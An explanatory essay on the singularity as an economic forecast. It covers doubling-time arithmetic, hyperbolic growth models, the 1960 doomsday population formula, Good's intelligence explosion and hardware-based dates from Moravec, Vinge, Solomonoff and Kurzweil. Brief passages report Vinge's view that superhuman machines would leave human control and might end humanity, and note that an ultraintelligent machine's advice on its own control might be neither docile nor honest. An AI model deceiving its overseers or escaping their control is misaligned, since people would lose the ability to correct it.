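# The technological singularity as an economic forecast: rapid doubling, peripheral humans and the dispute over the date

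## What the forecast says and how doubling times work

The technological singularity is the forecast that machines will surpass human abilities, causing a sudden, very large rise in economic growth and a break from earlier trends in human affairs. World output now grows by about 3 per cent a year, so it takes two decades or more to double. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued that machines with human-level intelligence could cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. He expected human labour to stop earning most of the income in such an economy.

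Some writers also use "singularity" to mean any radical change that technology brings. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. Some of the growth equations discussed below contain such a point.

### Four claims

The forecast joins four claims:

1. Machines come to surpass human abilities.
2. The world economy then doubles far faster than it does now.
3. Humans become peripheral.
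4. This happens by some stated date.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others, for example by expecting superhuman machines but doubting the fast doubling. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to gain knowledge. If the economy can grow only as fast as experiments, building work and shipping allow, superhuman machines could coexist with growth of 4 per cent.

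Fast doubling does not require superhuman machines. Hanson thinks machines would only need to do most important mental tasks as well as people do, since factories could produce such workers much faster than parents and schools can. Roodman (2020), at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, projected an explosion of output in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, using an equation that does not include artificial intelligence.

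Humans could also become peripheral without any acceleration in growth. If machines took over one occupation after another during the next 150 years while output kept growing at 3 per cent a year, wages would end up as a very small share of income.

Hanson's account of what human-level machines would do to the economy does not depend on when they arrive. In 2008 he guessed that copying the human brain in software offered the best chance of achieving such machines within a century. A reader could accept his whole economic account and still expect the machines in three centuries, or never.

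### Doubling times

An economy that grows by a fraction g each year is (1 + g)^T times its original size after T years. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for T gives the doubling time, where ln is the natural logarithm:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

At low rates, dividing 70 by the percentage comes close enough.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after ten years, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
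| 3% | about 23 years | 1.3 |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 1.6 |
| 15% | about 5 years | 4 |
| 30% | about 2.6 years | 14 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |
| 409,500% | 1 month | about 10^36 |

The last row is a doubling every month, which multiplies output 4,096-fold in a year. In much of the recent literature, growth counts as explosive above 30 per cent a year. An economy growing at 30 per cent would need almost 32 years for the same twelve doublings. Two people who both expect explosive growth may therefore expect very different rates.

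Hanson put the present doubling time of world output at about 15 years, which corresponds to annual growth of 4.7 per cent. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) put growth at 3.5 per cent in 2025 and forecast 3.1 per cent for 2026, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At those rates, output would double in 20 to 23 years.

Most of the difference comes from the period each author has in mind. In a blog post, *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano listed how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. His figures, which rest on estimates by the economic historian Bradford DeLong, are 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, with the 15-year doubling ending in 1975. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that more than 20. Hanson read the long series as settling towards a steady 15 years,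 but on Christiano's list output doubled that fast only during the post-war boom. Roodman's estimate for recent decades is slightly faster than Christiano's, with output doubling between 2000 and 2019.

Some of the difference comes from how countries are weighted. The IMF's headline figure combines countries at purchasing power parity, using exchange rates that allow for lower prices in poorer countries. This gives fast-growing poorer economies more weight. On that basis, world growth averaged 3.4 per cent over 2007–16, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2025). At market exchange rates, growth averaged 2.4 per cent over 2008–17 and was forecast to be 2.6 per cent in 2026, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). At those two rates, output doubles in 27 to 29 years. The choice of weights matters little to a forecast of doubling in weeks, but anyone looking for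 the first signs of a speed-up could mistake a switch between measures for faster growth.

### Three shapes of acceleration

Ordinary growth forecasts assume a roughly constant percentage rate, which means exponential growth with a steady doubling time. Even this assumption is open to dispute. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) found strong evidence, across countries and periods, that it grows by adding similar amounts rather than by compounding. If so, its percentage growth rate falls over time and its doubling time lengthens.

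Forecasters of a singularity expect the growth rate to rise, but they differ on the shape of the curve. One possibility is a step, in which growth jumps once to a much higher rate and stays there. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described history this way, as a few long periods of roughly constant doubling time, each about a hundred times faster than the one before. After a step, the economy might double every month and continue at that rate, so output would be huge but finite at every date.

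The growth rate can instead rise steadily. If an economy starts at 3 per cent growth and gains one percentage point every year, with continuous compounding, its first doubling takes about nine years, the next just under five and the one after that just under four. The hundredth doubling is complete about 115 years from the start. Doubling times keep shrinking, but too slowly for output ever to reach infinity. Ord makes the same point about AI capability, noting that monthly growth of 10 per cent, then 20, then 30 is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. A rising growth rate is therefore not by itself evidence of hyperbolic growth, the more extreme curve.

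Under hyperbolic growth the percentage rate rises with the size of the economy itself, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. The simplest case is one in which each doubling takes half as long as the last. Let the first take 1,000 years, the second 500, the third 250, and so on:

1,000 + 500 + 250 + 125 + … = 2,000

If the first doubling of output takes 1,000 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years. After ten doublings, output is about a thousand times its original level and just under two years remain. After twenty, it is about a million times the original level and about 17 hours remain.

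The usual explanation for such a pattern is feedback. A bigger economy has more people and resources looking for better ways to produce things, and their discoveries make it bigger still. The equation, with Y for output, t for time and a and b for positive constants, is

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Dividing both sides by Y shows that the growth rate is aY^b, which goes up as Y goes up. (With b = 0 the rate would be a constant, and growth would be exponential.) If output starts at Y₀, the solution is

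Y(t) = (Y₀^(−b) − abt)^(−1/b)

The expression in the first bracket falls to zero at time t* = 1/(abY₀^b), the blow-up date, when Y becomes infinite. The starting growth rate is aY₀^b, so the blow-up comes 1/(b × starting growth rate) years after the start. Each doubling takes 2^(−b) times as long as the one before, so the halving series above is the case b = 1.

For an economy growing at 3 per cent a year, the blow-up is 33 years away if b = 1. Roodman estimated b at 0.55 from output since 10,000 BCE, and with that value the bare equation gives 61 years. His full model, which adds random shocks and depreciation, gives a median blow-up year of 2047. For the bare equation to reach infinity by then, growth in 2019 would have to have been about 6.5 per cent. The world economy grew about that fast in 2021, rebounding from the 2020 slump, but it has not sustained that pace. AI Impacts' *Historical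 economic growth trends* likewise reports that the long-run trend points to massive acceleration, but that growth over the last half-century has fallen very far behind it.

### Why the infinity is not a prediction

After thirty doublings in the halving series, about one minute is left before the blow-up date. The world would have to double its output in the next thirty seconds, and again in the fifteen seconds after that. Nobody expects this to happen, and the infinity is a sign that the equation leaves out something that must start to matter before that date.

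Roodman names three things the equation leaves out. It treats investment and invention as continuous, with every gain put to work at once, whereas real ones come in lumps and take time to spread. It holds fixed the way people divide output between consumption and investment, although they would surely change their habits if the economy were doubling every month. It also ignores the physical limits on production, which on Earth depends on a limited flow of usable energy, mostly from the sun. When Roodman let production deplete natural resources in a simulation, growth accelerated towards the explosion, resources plummeted and output fell to zero.

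The omission Ord emphasizes most is delay, though he writes about the capability of AI systems, not about output. He calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the generation time. If a round of improvement always takes at least, say, a month, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and finite gains from those rounds can't add up to infinity. Growth can still be faster than exponential for a while.

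The blow-up date is therefore best read as the latest time by which the equation must have stopped working. Output could then plateau, collapse, or keep growing at a very high but finite rate, and the equation does not predict which. A hyperbola might still describe output well for a long time before then, just as an exponential curve describes the spread of an infection well until few uninfected people remain. The test is whether growth rates rise with the size of the economy during that period.

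### Labour, machines and peripheral humans

Hanson argued in IEEE Spectrum that machines could change the growth rate by replacing human labour, which goes into almost everything. He estimated that the labour share, the fraction of national income paid to people for their work, was about two-thirds in rich countries. Most inventions affect a much smaller part of the economy. If a good that takes up a tenth of all spending became free, the resources released could raise output of everything else by about 11 per cent, but only once. Hanson therefore expected little extra growth even from a revolution in manufacturing.

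Whether a machine replaces workers depends on the task. Economists call two inputs substitutes if one can replace the other, and complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable. Hanson's example is the mass-produced car of the 1920s. It replaced the horse, which lowered the pay of saddle makers and stable hands, but it also made good design and good machine tools more valuable, which raised the pay of designers and machinists. In his view, the complementary effect has been stronger so far, with machines displacing relatively few people and mostly raising the incomes of others. He thought this could reverse quite abruptly if machines came close to human ability across a wide range of jobs at once, since a small further improvement would then carry them past people in all of those jobs.

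Whether machines complement people or substitute for them also affects growth. An economy can use part of its output to build more machines, but not to produce more adults. As long as machines and people are complements, each extra machine adds less than the last because there are too few people to work with it. Once machines can substitute for people in nearly every task, the economy can build its own workforce, and the shortage of people no longer limits growth. Much of the dispute about growth is about how complete the substitution has to be, because a few tasks that only humans can do might hold back all the rest.

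Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. If the share dropped from two-thirds to one-tenth while output rose a hundredfold, total pay would be 15 times as high. This is one reason to split the claim that humans become peripheral into three claims. Humans are peripheral to production if they could all stop working with little effect on output. They are peripheral in income if their work earns them only a trivial share of the economy's income. They are peripheral to decisions if their choices no longer have much effect on what firms and governments do.

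A person can be necessary to production without deciding anything, like a courier who takes every instruction from scheduling software, while a shareholder who has never worked may decide a great deal. In Hanson's scenario, human labour earns only a minor part of income, and fast machine minds in key positions push slow human committees to the margins. Yet people who own land or machine-making businesses see their wealth grow about as fast as the economy. He thought even a small part of this wealth would let humans live comfortably. That would help only people with a claim on it, because he expected wages to fall below what most people need to live if machines took over every task.

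## The first versions of the argument, 1958 to 1965

Three texts from 1958 to 1965 each contain only part of the forecast. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating change. Three researchers at the University of Illinois fitted a curve to world population and read a date off it. The statistician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design machines better than itself.

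### Ulam's recollection of von Neumann

John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who worked on game theory, quantum mechanics and early computers, died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam, who had known him for 25 years, wrote an account of his life for the American Mathematical Society, *John von Neumann* (1958). In it, Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that these seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

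That is all Ulam wrote on the matter. He gave no date and did not mention machine intelligence, although the same article covers von Neumann's work on computers and automata. He did not make clear whether he or von Neumann thought of the comparison. Just before the comparison, he quoted von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science and turn to entirely different things, so they may have had in mind a change in human concerns as much as in speed.

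Mathematicians use "essential singularity" for a point near which a function swings so wildly that it comes close to every possible value. If Ulam meant the term strictly, he was describing a future nobody can predict rather than a quantity that grows to infinity. A single sentence is weak evidence for that reading, and Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he had rushed the first draft to meet a deadline.

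### The doomsday formula

The Illinois paper has both a growth curve and a date, but no machines. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves, and he wrote the paper with two of his students. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with a population of N individuals that grows at a rate a, the birth rate minus the death rate:

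dN/dt = aN

If the per-capita growth rate a is constant, the population N grows exponentially. Biologists usually assume that a falls as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food and attract predators. The population then follows an S-shaped curve and levels off, as fruit fly populations do in milk bottles.

Von Foerster and his students thought that humans might be different because they can communicate. People form coalitions, and in the limit the whole species resembles a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition might be better at removing hazards and improving living conditions, so the growth rate could rise with numbers:

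a = a₀N^(1/k)

Putting this into the first equation gives the hyperbolic equation of the previous section, with 1/k in the place of b. Its solution is

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. The authors called it "doomsday".

To test the idea they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ almost to their own day, and threw out any that seemed to copy another. They then chose the three constants that minimised the squared errors:

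- t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The curve differed from the estimates by about 7 per cent on average. Since k is close to 1, the formula is roughly 180 billion divided by the number of years left until doomsday. Each doubling then takes about half the remaining time, as in the halving series. In 1960, with 67 years left, the next doubling would take about 34 years, and the one after that 17.

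"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also applies the formula to other periods. With the population figures he might have had, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. Run backwards, the curve gives a population of one about 200 billion years ago, some eight times the age that astronomers then gave the universe. The paper acknowledges that the assumption of communicating people loses its meaning so far back, and that the formula could therefore hold only over a limited range.

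*Science* printed critical letters and a reply under the title *Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961). Critics called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and the authors defended it with spirit, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). In 1962, the demographer Harold Dorn wrote that events would show the forecast to be unreliable in record time (The Week, *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*, 2026).

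Demographers also pointed out that a human population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. This limit is the biological counterpart of Ord's generation time, and it rules out an infinite population. But the formula's doubling time falls below nine months only in the spring of 2025, when the formula gives a population of about 120 billion. The objection therefore doesn't apply to the curve's first 64 years, and the curve failed long before 2025 for a different reason.

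### Comparing the formula with the actual population

Friday 13 November 2026 has now passed. The world had about 8.3 billion people that autumn (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*). The formula reaches that number in 2004. Pielke (2026) calculated in *Doomsday Friday* that it gives 26.6 billion for 2020.

For about three decades, though, the hyperbola did well. It gives 2.8 billion people for 1960, when the world had 3 billion, and 4.7 billion for 1987, by which time the population had passed 5 billion. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports an essay in *Science* by the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that conventional projections repeatedly underestimated population growth in the 1960s and 1970s, while the hyperbola was consistently more accurate.

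The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the formula began to lose accuracy around 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the actual population in 1994 was still above the formula's figure. Both can be true, because a population can be slightly above a curve but already growing too slowly to stay there. By 1994 the formula required growth of 3 per cent a year, while actual growth averaged 1.3 per cent between 1987 and 2026.

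The growth rate had peaked much earlier, in the 1960s, and has more than halved since, according to *Why Paul Ehrlich got everything wrong*, on the blog noahpinion. A hyperbola needs a growth rate that keeps rising, so the formula was failing within about a decade of publication. This did not show in the population totals for another 25 years. From 1960 to 1987 the formula's growth rate climbs from 1.5 to 2.5 per cent, averaging 1.9. Actual growth also averaged 1.9 per cent, but it was high early on and then slowed. A forecaster who checked only the 1987 population would have thought the formula still worked.

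### Why the population loop broke

The failure goes back to one assumption in the 1960 paper. Von Foerster and colleagues took the growth rate *a* to reflect, "in a sense", the population's living standard, so better living meant faster growth. This was reasonable while improvements mainly kept people alive. *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Origo, explains that the population boom came from medicine, hygiene and food production, which let more children survive, rather than from parents having more babies. Once child mortality fell, families had fewer children, particularly as contraception and city life spread.

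In the demographic transition, death rates fall first, the population grows quickly, and then birth rates fall too. Pielke links smaller families to rising incomes, more schooling and urbanisation. The formula's failure shows that greater prosperity stopped producing faster population growth, but not which of these changes mattered most, because they happened together in much of the world. The United Nations now projects that the world's population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

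The demographic transition matters for economic forecasts because it broke the feedback behind hyperbolic growth. Higher output had led to more people, who improved techniques and raised output further, a loop that the economist Michael Kremer later modelled formally. After the transition, output kept rising but no longer brought a matching increase in the number of people who might improve techniques.

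In *1960* (2019), the essayist Scott Alexander describes this as the cancellation of a singularity and suggests that artificial intelligence could revive it by turning money into researchers. If machines could do research and firms could buy more of them out of higher output, the feedback loop would resume without a rise in the birth rate. We can't tell from the population record for 1960 to 2026 whether machines will meet these conditions.

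Birchenall thinks von Foerster got the mathematics right but mistook the demographic conditions of his own time for permanent ones. He writes that someone who extrapolated Neolithic trends in 200 BCE would have expected today's population by the year 1000. His example counts against any forecast based only on a long curve, since the curve doesn't show when the conditions behind it are about to change.

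### How seriously the authors meant the date

The exact day, 13 November, was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that it was von Foerster's birthday. The date needed little adjustment, since the paper's estimate of 2026.87 already falls in mid-November, but the margin of error runs from 2021 to 2032.

MacEachern writes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never admitted in print that he was performing. His papers show that an earlier version had humanity "choke" to death, which he changed to "be squeezed". He once mistook a joking letter for a serious one himself and wrote a withering reply, learning of his mistake only at the last moment.

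Von Foerster seems to have meant the reasoning seriously, however. The paper's subtitle makes infinite population conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years, and its last part explains how to avoid it with a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. At the time that meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that von Foerster wanted to show that fixed models are hopeless for such systems and to urge people to act before finite resources forced them to.

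The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. The remedy came about mostly because families chose it, without any central control of world population. Many readers missed the paper's irony. In 1963 a witness from the chemical industry cited it to a Canadian parliamentary committee as an argument for pesticides, and textbooks quoted it at face value into the 1980s.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

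Good had been the chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. He gave talks on machine intelligence in 1962 and 1963 and finished a first draft in April 1963, according to flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. The result was *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The argument that made it famous takes only a few sentences:

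1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

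The first two steps are hard to dispute, since one is a definition and the other is plainly true. The third mostly follows from them. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, something much better at design than they are should be able to improve on their work. The inference has a small gap, because Good compared the machine with any one person, while large teams design computers. A machine could outdo every individual engineer and still fall short of ten thousand working together with their tools and factories. Running many copies of the machine might close that gap.

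The fourth step carries the weight. A machine that can design a better one need not start an explosion, because the improvements may get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. Suppose, for illustration, that intelligence has a scale on which percentages make sense, and that the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. What follows depends on the later gains:

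| Gain in each generation | Result |
|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, … | more than ten times the first machine after 25 generations |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … | twice the first machine after more than 600 generations |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, … | never more than about 21% above the first machine |

Every machine in the table designs a better one, as the third step requires, but only the first row resembles an explosion. Even that growth is no faster than exponential if each generation takes equally long to design and build. For the growth rate to rise, the gains would have to get larger or the generations shorter. Good therefore needed to assume that design gains do not shrink faster than intelligence grows. Modern growth models include more exact versions of this condition.

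Good argued for it only briefly, in a section on ultraintelligent machines and their value that takes up about four of the paper's roughly fifty pages. Much of the rest concerns meaning, memory and groups of brain cells, because Good believed that designing the first machine would require a better understanding of the human brain or human thought. He concentrated on how people might build that machine, and simply asserted that what he predicted next would "unquestionably" follow.

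People often quote the fifth step without its condition. In that condition, Good made the benefit of the last invention depend on people controlling the machine, and he expected the machine itself to explain how. People would then be relying on the machine's advice before they knew how to control it, and the first four steps give no reason to expect that the machine would be docile or its advice honest.

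Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. SuperintelligenceRecord, a website that tracks such forecasts, counts this one as wrong because the century ended without a machine that matched general human intelligence. One miss is only mild evidence against a probability slightly above a half, though it is stronger evidence against a confident forecast. The miss does not affect his argument about machine design, which describes what would follow once somebody had built the machine, whenever that might be.

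### The missing economics

None of these arguments gives a doubling time for the economy without further assumptions. Ulam gave no quantities. Von Foerster's formula counts people, so it yields a path for output only if one adds a figure for output per person. He predicted that our great-great-grandchildren would run out of room, but did not estimate what they would earn. The formula also makes people the source of growth, which is nearly the opposite of making them peripheral.

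In Good's argument, machines do displace people, but only from invention. The argument does not address wages or the rate of economic growth. People who no longer needed to invent anything might still earn a living by building houses or looking after the sick, or machines might do that work as well. Better designs might raise output by a few per cent a year or by far more, depending on how quickly anyone could build the factories, power stations and machines they required.

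## Dates drawn from computing power, 1983 to 2005

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, named the singularity. In an interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first using the term on a panel in 1982. He used it in print in January 1983, in the magazine *Omni*. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

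Ulam recalled von Neumann talking about the pace of progress in general, whereas Vinge named a cause, the creation of minds smarter than ours. In the *Omni* passage he said only that this would happen "soon", but at a NASA symposium a decade later he gave dates. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) described four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and surpass us, or large computer networks might do so together with their users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain.

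Three of the four routes depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his date mainly on the steady improvement of computers. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He named years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

Soon afterwards, Vinge wrote, "the human era will be ended". He expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work, leaving the truly productive jobs to a shrinking elite, so people would become peripheral to production before the singularity. After it, they would be peripheral to decisions too, since a superhuman machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. He thought human extinction was possible, and that no government could prevent any of this, because each advance in automation is so valuable to competitors that a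 ban would only let someone else make the advance first. He expected technical progress to become far faster, but gave no growth rate for the economy.

Vinge also wrote that if he were wrong, hardware would stop improving early in the 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complicated chips. The world would then have very powerful computers but no runaway progress.

### From the retina to a year

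Vinge took his hardware trend from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, set out the method in its most developed form:

1. **Estimate what the brain does.** The retina, a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second.
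2. **Extrapolate the price of computing.** Moravec plotted the computing power that $1,000 would buy, using 150 machines built since 1900. It had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s.
3. **Read off the year.** A home computer in 1997 managed a little over 100 MIPS. It needed to become a million times as powerful, which takes 20 doublings. At one doubling a year that gives 2017, at 18 months 2027, and at two years 2037. Moravec settled on the 2020s.

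Large errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power change the date little. If the brain needs ten times as much computing as Moravec thought, the date moves by 3.3 doublings, or five years at 18 months each. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom took an upper bound a thousand times higher than Moravec's estimate, enough to simulate every neuron. He still expected supercomputers to reach it by 2015 or 2024, depending on the doubling time. Only a much larger error would move the date far. At the 1992 workshop that Vinge described, a minority thought computers might be ten orders of magnitude short of the brain, which would add decades.

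Moravec used chess to support his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and another value would have supported a different estimate, so the comparison is weak evidence.

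Moravec's estimate also assumes that programmers will find efficient programs to do the work of whole groups of neurons, as they had for the retina. It allows about 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which he admitted is probably too few to simulate a real one.

### How Moravec's dates moved

Moravec revised both the estimate and the date several times, as he recounted in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004):

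| Written | Operations per second | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | a project on the scale of the Apollo programme | mid-1980s |
| late 1970s | 1 trillion | a supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | about 2000 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | a $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | a $1,000 computer | about 2030 |

The early dates depended on spending that never happened. By the mid-1980s Moravec had given up on anyone paying for an AI supercomputer, so he waited for ordinary machines to become powerful enough. His estimate of the brain's computing power rose tenfold between the last two rows because he switched from scaling up the retina by number of neurons to scaling it up by volume. Faster falls in the price of computing in the 1990s offset the increase.

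Moravec's dates of 2010 and 2040 refer to different things, though people sometimes accuse him of moving his forecast from one to the other. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to have the power of a brain before 2010. His *Scientific American* article *Rise of the Robots* (Moravec, 1999) gave the 2040 date for a freely moving machine with the intellectual abilities of a human being. That is close to the 1988 book's date for machines that surpass people in every important way, which it put up to fifty years ahead, in 2038.

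In the 1999 article, Moravec also foresaw companies without human employees or investors. People would be peripheral to production and live like comfortable retirees, but they would still help write the laws that governed the companies.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

Moravec and Vinge extended a trend. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of machine learning, had already asked how the trend would change once machines joined the people producing it. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used two equations:

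dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and equivalent machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the yearly spending on machine researchers, in units that would buy a whole new community at the starting price. The first equation gives the number of machine researchers that the money buys. The second makes the percentage rate at which computing improves proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set A at 0.173, so that the human community alone would halve the cost of computing every four years. Together the equations give

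dc/dt = R + (A/2)(c² − 1)

Once c is large, the c² term dominates and growth is hyperbolic, with each doubling taking about half as long as the last. Spending stays constant, but researchers make computing cheaper, so the same budget buys more researchers, who make computing cheaper still. For any positive budget, c reaches infinity at a finite date. Solomonoff calculated that this takes 4.6 years if R is 1, 11 years if R is 0.1 and 21.5 years if R is 0.01.

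To turn this into calendar years, he guessed that hardware equal to one brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would cost $100 billion. If the cost halved every four years, it would fall to $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on makes R equal to 0.1 and puts the "infinity point" in about 2036.

Nearly all the growth comes at the end. The community takes more than five years to double, then reaches ten times its original size about 14 months before the infinity point and a hundred times about six weeks before.

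Solomonoff expected the community to become at least a hundred times the original, but did not believe it would become infinite. He compared this change to a century of inventions, from relativity to lasers, arriving in one year. He acknowledged that his equations depended on the cost of computing continuing to fall exponentially, and that for technologies not yet discovered there was only "a faith based on performance of the past".

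The second equation is more questionable. It assumes that twice as many researchers always produce twice the percentage improvement, however many discoveries they have already made, and that nobody has to wait for a factory or an experiment. It also describes research into computers, so a research community a hundred times larger need not make the whole economy grow a hundred times as fast.

The starting date of 2025 accounts only for hardware. Solomonoff saw the lack of a general theory of problem solving as the worst bottleneck, and thought the theory could take one to fifty years. His four-year halving time was also cautious. With the 18-month doublings that Moravec recorded for the 1980s, the hardware would have been cheap enough by 2000, but nobody had software to run on it then.

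### Kurzweil's law and his two dates

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who worked on machines that read text and recognise speech, brought these ideas to a much larger audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). His central claim, which he called the law of accelerating returns, was that technological progress is exponential or faster because each generation of a technology helps people build the next and success attracts more money. He argued that a single technology follows an S-shaped curve and levels off, but then another replaces it. Computing had already passed from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected progress in integrated circuits to slow by about 2020 and another technology, perhaps carbon nanotubes, to take over.

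Kurzweil then applied the hardware method with a higher estimate of the brain's computing power, 10^16 calculations a second. He expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and the same computing power to cost $1,000 by around 2020. He expected brain scans to supply the software, giving a working model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone.

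Kurzweil set the singularity at 2045, by which time he expected machine intelligence to exceed all the human intelligence of 2005 about a billionfold. He could have chosen a threshold of a million or a trillion instead, because nothing special happens to his curve in 2045. Solomonoff's infinity point, by contrast, comes from an equation that breaks down at that date. Kurzweil also expected people to merge with the machines through implants, so in his version humans need not become peripheral.

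In 2024 Kurzweil published a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. He still expected human-level AI roughly on his original schedule, according to *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a review of his economics by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank.

### Hardware without software

The oldest objection to the hardware method is that a powerful computer is useless for this purpose until somebody knows how to program it. Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought in the 1970s that existing computers were already good enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. He joked that it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. The neuroscientist David Linden later raised a related objection to Kurzweil's use of brain scans, arguing that data about the brain might grow exponentially while understanding of it grew only linearly.

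Moravec replied that good programs tend to appear once researchers have computers that can run them. Between 1960 and 1990 general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold, but the machines used for AI stayed at about 1 MIPS because budgets fell as fast as prices. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he traced AI research's move from $10 million supercomputers in the 1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. After 1990 the power available to AI programs doubled every year, and machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive across the country.

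This explanation fits the timing well, but it doesn't separate the effect of hardware from that of thirty years of accumulated ideas. If hardware had been the only obstacle, a few researchers with access to a supercomputer should have pulled far ahead. Moravec could cite chess as a field where this happened, since companies donated their best machines for the publicity, but chess is a narrow task.

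A second weakness is the quantity Moravec measured. According to *Hans Moravec*, a page on a wiki about Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought Moravec had no reason to equate the brain's processing power with the power a machine needs for general intelligence. A program might need far less, or far more if its designers understood the problem badly. Moravec also based his date on the computing power needed to run a finished program, whereas later forecasters estimated the much larger amount needed to train one. He knew about the difference, and in 1998 he suggested that factories might train robots on computers a thousand times as powerful as those the robots would carry. At his own doubling times, a thousandfold increase in computing power would take between 10 and 20 years.

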